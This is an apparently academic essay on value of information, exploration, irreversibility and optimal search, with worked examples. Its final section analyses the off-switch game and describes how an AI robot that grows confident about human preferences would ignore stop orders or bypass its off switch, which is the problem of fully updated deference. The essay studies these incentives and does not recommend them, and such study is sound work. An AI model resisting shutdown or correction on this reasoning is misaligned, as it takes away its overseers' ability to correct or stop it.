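$$\mathrm{VPI} = s\int_{d/s}^{\infty}\Big(z-\frac ds\Big)\varphi(z)\,dz \;=\; s\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac ds\right) - \frac ds\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac ds\right)\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The last step uses the fact that the integral of $z\varphi(z)$ from any point upward equals $\varphi$ at that point. If B has the higher mean, the agent gains by switching from B to A, and by symmetry the formula is the same with $d = b - a$.

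For B, $d$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 3.46, so $d/s$ is 0.144 and the formula gives 1.15. This is roughly the 44% chance that B is better than A multiplied by 2.6, the average amount by which it is better in those cases.

So the agent that rejects B would pay more than A is worth to learn B's value. If it paid 1.10, then 56% of the time it would learn that A was better and end up with −0.10. Most people would not call that cautious, but the agent accepts it because its average result, 2.15 minus the fee, is 1.05, which is more than the 1 it would get by taking A without paying.

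The following table shows the formula's results for the variations on B that changed the ranking earlier, and for one more with a spread of 1. A is worth 1 throughout.

| Option B | Posterior mean | Posterior spread | Choice without information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 3.46 | A | 1.15 |
| Smaller posterior spread | 0.5 | 1.00 | A | 0.20 |
| Less noise in the estimate | 1.6 | 1.79 | B | 0.45 |
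| Higher prior average | 2.75 | 3.46 | B | 0.68 |
| Higher estimate | 1.0 | 3.46 | Tie | 1.38 |
| Wider prior | 1.5 | 6.00 | B | 2.15 |

Posterior spread had no effect on which option the corrected agent picked, but it has a large effect on what information is worth to the agent. In the first two rows, the agent expects the same value from B and makes the same choice, but information is worth almost six times as much when the spread is 3.46. The agent with the wider prior would take B if it had to choose immediately. Checking B first is still worth more to it than B's posterior mean, because B could turn out to be much worse than A. An agent therefore has reason to investigate options it likes as well as options it has rejected.

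The table also shows that ignorance about B makes the agent want to learn about it. People hope for this behaviour when they expect an uncertain agent to investigate before acting, but it also draws the agent's attention to the least familiar options.

An agent that skipped the correction, taking the raw estimate of 2 as B's mean and the noise as B's spread, would value perfect information at 2.29, exactly double the corrected figure. That is too high, because the real benefit to this agent would be 1.65. This benefit still exceeds the corrected agent's 1.15 because, without the information, the uncorrected agent would mistakenly choose B.

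Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the agent can run a test on B whose noise variance is 12, a quarter of the noise variance of the original estimate. B's posterior variance is also 12. The agent doesn't know which way the test will move B's posterior mean, but it can work out how far the mean is likely to move. The variance of the updated mean is

$$\tilde s^{\,2} = \frac{s^4}{s^2+\sigma_{\text{test}}^2} = \frac{144}{12+12} = 6,$$

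so the updated mean has a spread of 2.45. Putting 2.45 in place of $s$ in the formula gives about 0.75. The test removes half of the variance and provides about two-thirds of the value of perfect information. Repeating the original study, with its noise variance of 48, would be worth 0.40.

These prices are in the same units as A and B because the agent is risk-neutral. For agents that aren't, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures, the rise in expected utility and the most the agent should pay, and advises against using the first to compare different decisions when risk attitude matters. Some risk attitudes can even lead an agent to refuse free information.

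### When a bad prior stops the agent from looking

If B's posterior mean is low enough, the agent won't take B or spend a noticeable amount to learn about it. With a posterior mean of −20 and the same spread of 3.46, the gap is about six spreads, and the formula puts the value of learning about B at roughly four ten-billionths. A raw estimate of 2 would lead to a posterior mean this low only if the prior average were about −27.

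A strong enough pessimistic prior of the kind Dearnaley proposed could thus keep an agent from either choosing extreme states or investigating them, without any change to its decision rule.

An option with a low average can still be worth investigating, depending on the size of the gap compared with the spread. Perfect information is worth 40% of the spread when the gap is zero, 8% when the gap is one spread, 0.8% at two and 0.04% at three. If B's posterior mean were −20 and its spread were 21, perfect information would be worth 1.75, which is more than information is worth to the agent in the original example, even though the agent would never take B without learning more.

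The value of information also depends on the shape of the distribution. A bell curve gives almost no probability to values six spreads from the mean. Suppose instead that B has a 0.7% chance of being worth 22 and is otherwise worth about −20.3. Its mean is still −20 and its spread still 3.46, but perfect information is now worth 0.14, hundreds of millions of times more than under the bell curve.

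This complicates Dearnaley's argument. He claims that unfamiliar states are probably bad, which lowers their expected value and makes the agent less likely to choose one. But he also claims that the agent knows little about what people would value in those states, which widens the range of values they might have and gives the agent more reason to investigate. The agent would lose interest in investigating only if it were confident that a state was bad, and by definition it has little direct evidence about extreme states. A general argument about how easily a good world can be spoiled could justify that confidence, but the prior would have to include it explicitly.

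### Repeating the calculation

An agent with several uncertain options and a limited number of tests has to decide which option to test next. Under the knowledge-gradient rule, it repeats the calculation above for each option to find how much one more test would raise the expected value of its final choice. It tests the option with the largest increase, updates its beliefs, and calculates again. When the tests run out, it takes the option with the highest posterior mean.

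Suppose a third option, C, has a posterior mean of 0.9 and a spread of 1, and the agent can test B or C with a noise variance of 12. A test of C is worth 0.07 and a test of B is worth 0.75, so the agent tests B first, even though C has the higher posterior mean. If a poor result lowers B's posterior mean to −4, another test of B is worth less than 0.0001 and the agent turns to C.

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2008) proved that this rule is the best possible when only one test remains and in the limit of infinitely many tests. In some special cases it is the best for any fixed number of tests, and in the others they bounded how far it can fall short. In their simulations it did about as well as other methods or significantly better.

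The rule looks only one test ahead, so it can miss the value of a longer investigation. Suppose B's posterior mean is −5 with the usual spread of 3.46, and each test is as noisy as the original study. One test is worth about 0.00002, because a single noisy result would very rarely raise B's estimate above A's. Twenty tests together are worth about 0.035. If each test costs 0.001, an agent that evaluates them one at a time stops immediately, while an agent that can plan a series spends 0.02 for an expected net gain of about 0.015. So a designer can't conclude from an agent's refusal of one small test of an extreme option that it would also refuse a large research programme.

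Questions that only help in combination cause the same trouble. Suppose B will lead to one of two outcomes, and the agent doesn't know which one it will be or which one people want. B is worth 10 if the outcome matches their wishes and −10 if it doesn't, and all four combinations are equally likely. Learning only which outcome B leads to, or only which one people want, is worth nothing, because the agent would still expect 0 from B and take A. Learning both is worth 4.5. The effect was smaller in Howard's bidding example, where the two facts were worth 29/96 together and their separate values added up to 28/96.

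### Information about the objective

The same pricing works when the agent is unsure which reward function it ought to maximize. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after the system has begun to act. Until then, the system maximizes its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible. One can ask what it would be worth to the system to hear the objective at the start. Write $V_R(\pi)$ for the expected value of plan $\pi$ under reward function $R$. The answer is

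$$E_R\big[\max_\pi V_R(\pi)\big] - \max_\pi E_R\big[V_R(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The second term is what the system gets by maximizing the mean reward. As before, the inequality holds because once the system knows $R$, it can still follow the plan that was best for the mean reward, and sometimes it can do better.

For the agent that gave equal probability to two reward functions, B is worth 3.96 under one and −2.96 under the other. If the agent could find out which one is right, it would take B half of the time, and the information would be worth 1.48 on average. This is more than the 1.15 in the bell-curve case, which has the same mean and spread.

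Learning which candidate is right is worth 49.75 if the two values are 100.5 and −99.5, and 50 if they are 102 and −99. Extreme disagreement about the objective therefore gives the agent a strong reason to seek evidence about what people want, if it can get any. Shah said nobody needs to program this mechanism in.

If B were worth 0.9 under one candidate and −99 under the other, however, the information would be worth nothing, because B would be worse than A under both. An agent can therefore lose its incentive to learn about its objective long before it knows what people value.

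### Curiosity as part of the objective

The agent values all of this information only instrumentally, because it may lead to a better choice. Designers can also make an agent value information for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, researchers often add a reward for curiosity so that the agent explores.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a related approach from neuroscience in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. Their agent minimizes a single quantity called expected free energy. One way to break it down includes an extrinsic value, which is higher when the agent expects to observe what it prefers, and an intrinsic value, which is the amount it expects to learn about the world. They regard this as a principled balance that makes special exploration bonuses unnecessary. But the intrinsic value rewards learning whether or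 not the result could affect a decision.

The test of B with noise variance 12 halves B's variance from 12 to 6, which is an information gain of $\tfrac12\log_2(12/6)$, or half a bit, whatever B's posterior mean is. But the test is worth 0.75 to the corrected agent when that mean is 0.5 and practically nothing when it is −20. An agent whose objective counted each bit as worth 1 would give up as much as 0.5 for the test even when it was sure that it would never want B.

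A built-in interest in information need not draw an agent toward unfamiliar places. Expected free energy can also be broken down into risk and ambiguity, and Da Costa and colleagues say that reducing ambiguity leads to something like the streetlight effect, in which a person who has lost their keys searches first where the light is good. An agent that seeks to reduce ambiguity might prefer a familiar place where its observations are easy to interpret. Still, a prior pessimistic enough to remove all instrumental interest in an extreme state doesn't affect a separate reward for curiosity, so a designer who relies on such a prior has to check that training hasn't added such a reward.

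## Trying, testing or waiting: when mistakes can and cannot be undone

The calculation of the value of information about B assumed that the agent could learn what B is worth before choosing. Sometimes, though, the agent can learn this only by choosing B, and sometimes it can find out simply by waiting. What the agent does in these cases depends largely on whether it can switch away from B later, as a two-period choice shows.

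### Two periods

Suppose the agent chooses between A and B in each of two periods. A is worth 1 each time. B is worth the same unknown amount both times, with a posterior mean of 0.5 and a posterior spread of 3.46, as before. Choosing B once reveals its value exactly. The agent adds the values from the two periods without discounting the second.

If the agent can drop B after one try, trying it first gives

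$$0.5 + E[\max(1, v_B)] = 0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65,$$

while A twice gives 2. The 2.15 is A's value plus the 1.15 that perfect information about B is worth. So the agent tries B. It expects to lose 0.5 in the first period by doing so, and to gain 1.15 in the second, when it can keep B or go back to A. This agent has corrected for the optimizer's curse and has no taste for risk, yet it goes straight to the option that it expects to be worse.

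If B is permanent, taking it at the start gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is less than 2, so the agent avoids it. A test beforehand is worth up to 2.29, because knowing B's value would let the agent commit to the better option for both periods and expect 2 × 2.15 = 4.29 instead of 2. When the agent can drop B, the same test is worth only 1.65, because trying B already provides part of the information. Permanence therefore stops the agent from taking B untested and increases the value of testing it.

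Now replace B with a permanent option that looks better than A. Option C has a posterior mean of 1.5 and a spread of 3.46 (it is a different option from the C in the earlier example about choosing tests). Taking C at the start gives 3. But suppose C's value will come out after one period whatever the agent does. Then the agent can take A first and choose afterwards, which gives

$$1 + E[\max(1, v_C)] = 1 + 2.65 = 3.65.$$

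In the first period, the agent declines the option with the higher mean because it is waiting for information. In the second period, it will take C about 56% of the time. Someone who watched only the first period might mistake this waiting for risk aversion.

| Option | Can the agent drop it? | How its value comes out | Best plan | Total | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | By trying it | Try B, then take the better option | 2.65 | A twice: 2 |
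| B | No | Only by taking it | A twice | 2 | B from the start: 1 |
| B | No | Free test beforehand | Test, then commit to the better option | 4.29 | A twice, without the test: 2 |
| C | Yes | By trying it | Try C, then take the better option | 4.15 | A first, then C: 2.5 |
| C | No | After one period anyway | A first, then take the better option | 3.65 | C from the start: 3 |
| C | No | Only by taking it | C from the start | 3 | A first, then C: 2.5 |

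The last row shows that an agent may not hesitate before doing something permanent. C is as permanent there as in the row above, and the agent is as unsure about it, but it takes C at once because it would learn nothing by waiting. It would also take C at once if the chance to do so lapsed after the first period.

A single inequality decides both whether to try a droppable option that looks worse than A and whether to wait before taking a permanent one that looks better. Let $d$ be the gap between the option's posterior mean and 1, and let there be $n$ periods. Trying or waiting costs $d$ once. From the second period on, it brings in the value of perfect information for that gap, so the agent does it if

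$$d < (n-1)\,\mathrm{VPI}(d).$$

A longer future makes the same agent more willing to try options it can drop and more willing to wait before taking permanent ones. With two periods and a spread of 3.46, the gap can be as large as 0.96. The agent will try a droppable option with a mean barely above zero, but will hold off on a permanent one with a mean of 1.9. With a hundred periods, the gap can reach 5.96, and the agent will try droppable options with means down to about −5 and wait before taking permanent ones with means up to about 7.

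### The irreversibility effect

Economists studying wilderness preservation worked out the case of option C in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that the prospect of learning gives a decision-maker a reason to delay an irreversible investment, even if delay has disadvantages.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. Someone decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it, and development is permanent. Write $G_1(0)$ and $G_1(1)$ for the first-period benefits of preserving and developing, and $G_2(0)$ and $G_2(1)$ for the uncertain benefits in the second period, which become clear just before the second decision. Then

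$$\text{preserve now: } G_1(0) + E\big[\max\{G_2(0), G_2(1)\}\big], \qquad \text{develop now: } G_1(1) + E[G_2(1)].$$

An analyst who overlooks learning uses $\max\{E[G_2(0)], E[G_2(1)]\}$ instead of the expected maximum. Fisher remarks that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake. It undervalues preservation by the difference between the two quantities, which economists call the quasi-option value. This is the value of information to a decision-maker who has not yet developed the land. If A is preservation and C is development, the quasi-option value is 1.15. An analyst who leaves it out values taking A first at 2.5 and therefore takes C, which is worth 3. Taking A first is actually worth 3.65, so a careful analyst waits.

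The result in this model does not require risk aversion. Fisher points out that it holds with benefits measured in money, whereas an older notion of option value did depend on risk aversion and could be negative. He also shows that the quasi-option value equals the value of postponing an investment in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's model, where a firm decides whether to build a factory before it knows which way the price of its product will move. Postponing is valuable only because the firm will learn something while it is still free to act on it. OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis likewise adds the chance to gather new information as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

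The result is less secure when an agent can commit by degrees, as real agents often can, for instance by developing a third of the land. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines the effect for such cases: a decision-maker who expects to learn more should choose a first step at least as flexible as the one they would choose if they expected to learn less. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect holds widely, although earlier writers had concluded from apparent exceptions that it often fails, and that the two real exceptions are unusual. One requires an oddly shaped benefit function. The other arises when people save for an uncertain future and care a great deal about keeping their consumption even over time. In simulations that separated this preference from risk aversion, the preference for even consumption caused the failure.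 Neither exception applies to the agent choosing between A and C, which makes an all-or-nothing choice and simply adds up its values.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more intuitive condition, which is that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

Narain and colleagues also show that the flexible choice isn't always the smaller one. In their example, a firm must choose how much machinery to own before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. A small stock of machinery leaves the firm the widest range of possible output if workers can easily do the machines' job, while a large stock does if they can't. An agent that wants to keep its options open may therefore start by acquiring resources, which isn't what people usually want from a cautious AI system.

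### Which option to inspect first

The agent's investigations usually cost something, and it may have several options to investigate. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. In it, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and an unknown reward that is independent of the others. She may open as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best reward she has found, or a fallback reward if that is better. She must decide in what order to open the boxes and when to stop.

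Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward $z$ that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box with $z$ still available. If the cost of opening is $c$ and she doesn't discount the future, $z$ solves

$$c = E[\max(x - z,\, 0)],$$

where $x$ is the reward in the box. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop as soon as the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation prices of all the closed boxes. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she can work it out without considering the rest.

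The resulting order can put the option that seems worse first. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes a year, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and will save 240 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10%, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker, and its savings are higher on average and vary less. Yet starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega goes first because its reservation price, allowing for interest, is about 58, while alpha's is about 56.

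*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later research, attributes this order to what the searcher learns about its later moves. If omega succeeds, the department can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. The advantage is small in this example, but Weitzman proves more generally that spreading out a box's possible rewards without changing their average raises its reservation price. Of two boxes that are otherwise alike, Pandora should therefore open the riskier one first. If two boxes can only succeed or fail and offer the same expected net gain, she should start with the one less likely to succeed.

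Suppose the agent can inspect B or D for 0.2 each, with A as its fallback. D is the option from the earlier example about choosing tests, with a posterior mean of 0.9 and a spread of 1. B's reservation price is 4.6 and D's is 1.4, so the agent inspects B first, as it did under the knowledge-gradient rule. There is about a 40% chance that B turns out to be worth more than 1.4, in which case the agent takes B without inspecting D.

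The reservation price also doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. Weitzman notes that rearranging the probability below $z$ leaves $z$ unchanged, because Pandora can always leave a disappointing reward in its box. So if B might be worth minus a billion instead of −5, the agent inspects it just as early, even though B's average value is now terrible. Provided that inspection is harmless, a terrible possible outcome discourages the agent from taking an option without discouraging it from inspecting that option.

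Looking isn't always harmless, and Weitzman mentions in a footnote that the model can include this. Let $1-\beta$ be the probability that opening the box causes an accident that ends the search and wipes out all rewards. The equation becomes

$$c = \beta\,E[\max(x-z,\,0)] - (1-\beta)\,z.$$

An accident probability of 5% lowers B's reservation price from 4.6 to 3.4. With only B to inspect and A to fall back on, the agent would inspect B unless that probability was above 44%. It accepts this much risk because in an accident it would lose only the rewards it would otherwise have had. If an accident also did 1,000 units of damage, the agent would inspect B only if the probability was below about 0.09%. Its caution about inspection therefore depends on whether its values include the damage.

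Weitzman lists several conditions for his rule. If Pandora can open only one box, she should open alpha. Risk aversion or a short deadline moves the search toward safer boxes. Another condition is that she cannot take a box unopened. *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box* (Doval, 2017) drops that condition, so the searcher can save the inspection cost by taking a box unopened, at the risk of finding less in it than expected. Both the order of opening and the stopping rule can then differ from Weitzman's. Doval's case is the realistic one for an AI system, because nothing forces an agent to test a plan before carrying it out. The agent choosing between A and C in a single period would skip any test of C that cost more than 1.15 and take C untested.

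### Learning by trying

When the only way to learn about an option is to take it, the standard model is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and each pull of a lever yields both a payout and information about that machine. The best strategy is again to calculate a number for each option, here called the Gittins index, and always choose the option with the highest. An option's index is the steady payment per period that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option while free to switch to the payment later. *Gittins Index, Pandora’s Box, and Miller’s Model of Learning and Labor Market* (Heckman 2021) treats Pandora's boxes and job search as applications of the same idea.

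For an option like B, which reveals its value on the first try, the index $g$ is easy to find. If each period counts $\beta$ times as much as the one before (here $\beta$ is only a discount factor), then

$$g - 0.5 = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,E[\max(v_B - g,\,0)].$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, B's index is 3.6, although its posterior mean is only 0.5. A has an index of 1 because its value is certain. The agent would therefore try B even if A's value were three times as high. An agent that cared less about the future, with $\beta = 0.5$, would give B an index of 1.5.

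The Gittins rule is optimal only if the options are independent, each option stays unchanged while the agent tries another, and the agent can always return to the others. An option that is permanent or fatal violates the last condition.

### Levers that can kill

Dearnaley objects to bandit models partly for this reason. A player can learn how a slot machine pays out only by playing it. Repeated pulls are a bad way to explore if a single pull can end the player's ability to learn or cause an enormous loss. He points out that people who train simple learning systems on video games with lava pits usually give them unlimited lives. An agent with only one life would soon die if it explored the same way.

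Dearnaley adds that the real world has warning signs, such as lava's glow, odd smell and heat. A robot that has never met lava but once burned its gripper in a fire can guess that lava is a more intense version of the same thing, and can test the guess by throwing in a twig. He concludes that bandit models predict a capable AI's behaviour poorly, and compares using them to predicting a scientist's behaviour from models of insects.

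This is a sound criticism of exploring blindly. Weitzman concedes much of it by listing correlated rewards among the things his model omits. If opening one box also taught Pandora about the others, the best order could be very complicated, though he finds it plausible that she should start with boxes that tell her about many others. But the twig doesn't make the agent less interested in the lava. Suppose B is permanent, and the agent can examine a harmless stand-in whose value has a correlation of 0.8 with B's. The posterior mean of B will then have a spread of 2.77 (0.8 times 3.46), and the examination is worth up to 1.75 to the agent, compared with 2.29 for a direct test. The agent commits to B about 43% of the time after examining the stand-in, but would never take B without a test.

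Dearnaley's argument therefore supports testing over trying. It gives no reason to expect an agent to be indifferent to extreme states. An agent that is good at finding safe tests may end up in extreme states more often, because it can rule out the bad ones first. This is a good result if its tests are reliable, but if they share a flaw with its prior, they will clear some states that they should have ruled out.

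The argument also applies less to an agent that does the whole calculation than to one that follows a simple exploration rule. An expected-value maximizer already counts the possibility of a fatal try. Return to the B that the agent can drop, where trying B beats taking A twice by 0.65, and add a small probability $q$ that a try is fatal, at a cost of a billion. The agent now tries B only if

$$(1-q)\,2.65 - 10^9 q > 2,$$

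which means that $q$ has to be below about one in 1.5 billion. An agent with that possibility in its posterior will look for a twig, or leave B alone if there isn't one. If the possibility never occurred to it, or it thinks the probability is one in ten billion, it will try B.

### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that some agents will destroy themselves by exploring. The agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step in an unknown environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still available from its current situation. This requirement seems modest, since an agent that falls into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

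They prove that, under the stricter version of this property, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of its power to act. Under the weaker version, which only requires the agent to do well on average over time, the event must either happen or stop being regularly accessible.

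The proof rests on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a hundred times and then gives it up for good. Some environment that a computer could simulate matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st try. The agent would never get that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. But if a course of action it must keep trying has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. At a risk of 1% a try, fewer than one agent in a hundred would survive 500 tries.

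The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring. The assumption isn't needed for the three asymptotically optimal agents they examine in detail, since those try everything anyway. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

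The harm comes from requiring an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he might be missing out by never trying. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump, but a Bayesian expected-value maximizer doesn't have to, because it weighs the tiny probability of flying against the probability of dying.

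Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments. In a simplified version, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. The agent discounts each later step by 10%. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so exploring is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of one more try is then at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again, and it may have stopped one step too early. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues think that stopping is reasonable given what their theorem implies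 about the alternative.

So the theorem shows neither that the corrected agent will explore until it dies nor that it is safe. The Bayesian agent in the example explores early, when it knows least, and would do the same if the uncertain action carried a danger missing from its prior.

### Maximizers with a budget to protect

An expected-value maximizer can also look cautious or reckless when it has nothing left to learn. Weitzman discusses an old puzzle about a gold-mining machine that may break down for good after any dig. If mine $i$ holds $G_i$ of gold and breaks the machine with probability $q_i$, the best order is by $G_i/q_i$, highest first. Suppose one mine has 10 units and a 10% risk, and another has 30 units and a 50% risk. Starting with the safer mine gives an expected 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 units, while starting with the dangerous one gives 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35. The miner therefore leaves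 the dangerous mine until last, when no other gold is at stake, and then digs it despite the risk.

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of behaviour in general. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop if the budget reaches zero. It can never lose more than it has, so if its budget is 10, it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. They recognize that they use "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" in an unusual sense. The terms describe how the agent's choices look from outside, because the agent itself only maximizes total reward.

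In their example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a person who will end the conversation when their patience runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which is certain to earn 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise. The averages are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best if the assistant bears the full losses. With one round left and a patience budget of 10, the assistant can't lose more than 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9 and it chooses the extremely detailed answer. With a budget above 50, it would choose the moderate one.

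If many rounds lie ahead and the budget is low, the assistant asks for more detail to build up the person's patience slowly, because it would lose all its future rewards if the conversation ended. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward. At low budgets, an agent with a long horizon tends to protect its survival, while one near the end of its horizon ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. In the policies they computed, the agent stops choosing the risky action once the horizon reaches some length between 100 and 200 rounds.

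They assume that the agent knows all the probabilities, so none of this comes from curiosity or from correcting estimates. Two agents with the same posterior means can therefore treat an extreme option differently because one expects to run for longer. Even if the longer-running agent behaves prudently at first, its prudence may not last until its final round.

Because of the cap on losses, raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 also would not change the behavior of an assistant with a budget of 10, which would still count the loss as 10. Its designers, however, may bear the full loss of 100, or worse, after the conversation ends. To change its behavior, they have to make a safe action more attractive, which is possible only if some action cannot lead to the worst outcome. In the last round of the example, a reward of more than 9 for the neutral response would be enough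 to make the assistant ask for more detail.

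## Learning from people, and why deference ends

An agent that is unsure of its objective can learn about it from people as well as from tests and trials. But people can also tell the agent to stop, or switch it off, and an agent that wants their information may not want to be stopped. Deference means letting a person make the decision. Corrigibility is stronger, because a corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown even when it expects no benefit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and colleagues' definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have incentives to resist.

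### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot with three options. It can take a proposed action immediately and bypass human oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting a person either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows how much they would value the action.

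Let $U$ be the value of the action, and let the robot's beliefs about $U$ have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 3.46, as they did for option B. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action whenever $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth

$$E[\max(U,0)] = 0.5\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{3.46}\right) + 3.46\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{3.46}\right) = 1.65.$$

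This is 1.15 more than the robot gets by acting. The gain equals the value of perfect information about B, because the gap between the two alternatives is again 0.5. Even without a rule about obedience, the robot leaves its off switch alone because the person holding it has that information, much as Howard's company would listen to a clairvoyant.

People do make mistakes, though. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, however much is at stake. Deferring is then worth

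$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E[\max(U,0)] + \varepsilon\,E[\min(U,0)] = 1.65 - 2.79\,\varepsilon ,$$

which is more than 0.5 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 41%. So a very uncertain robot will defer even to quite an unreliable person. The next table keeps the mean at 0.5 and reduces the spread.

| Robot's spread | Deferring to a perfect person | Gain over acting | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
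|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | 1.65 | 1.15 | 41% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | practically zero | about 1 in 100 million |

How much an order to stop changes the robot's estimate depends on the robot's spread. Suppose the person giving the order is wrong 10% of the time. If the robot's spread is 3.46, the order lowers the expected value of the action from 0.5 to −1.9, so the robot would choose to stop. If its spread is 0.5, the order lowers the expected value only to 0.07. This is still positive even though the robot has taken the order into account as evidence, so it would ignore the order if it could.

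A constant error rate is a harsh assumption. It resembles the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, in which an irrational human picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call that unrealistic. In their version, the person judges the value of each alternative with some random noise and picks the one that looks better. If the robot's mean is $\mu$, its spread is $s$ and the noise in each judgment has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their formula for deferring reduces in this example to

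$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{q}\right) + \frac{s^2}{q}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{q}\right), \qquad q = \sqrt{s^2 + 2\sigma^2}.$$

With a mean of 0.5, a spread of 3.46 and noise of the same size, the person is wrong about 30% of the time and deferring is worth 1.06. It would be worth only 0.81 if the error rate were 30% no matter how far apart the two alternatives were. Deferring to noisy judgment is worth more because the person errs mostly when the alternatives are close in value, and those mistakes lose little.

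However, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about people's preferences never does best by deferring to a fallible person. A robot that uses a single best guess about them counts as certain, even if the guess is poor. In 1,000 simulations, they gave robots 30 noisy statements of preference and compared four ways of learning from them. The robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. The other three, which tracked their uncertainty exactly or approximately, made similar decisions to one another.

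Benavoli and colleagues also consider the downside of asking. If there is any downside at all, a robot that is certain won't ask even a perfect person. They conclude that people who want to keep supervising a robot shouldn't penalize it for sending them messages.

### Deference that runs out

Since the robot defers only because it is uncertain, it defers less as it learns. Suppose it learns about people's preferences from observations that each have a noise variance of 12. After 47 observations, the spread of its estimate has fallen from 3.46 to 0.5, and after about 1,200 it has fallen to 0.1. If the mean of its estimate is still 0.5 by then, the robot has no practical reason to defer.

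The article *updated deference* describes a scheme in which designers make an AI unsure of its own target and have it believe that people know more about that target than it does. People could then ask it to shut down on the grounds that they can pursue its target better without it. But such an AI usually has a better option, which is to learn the target by observing people. After that, it has no reason to defer to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

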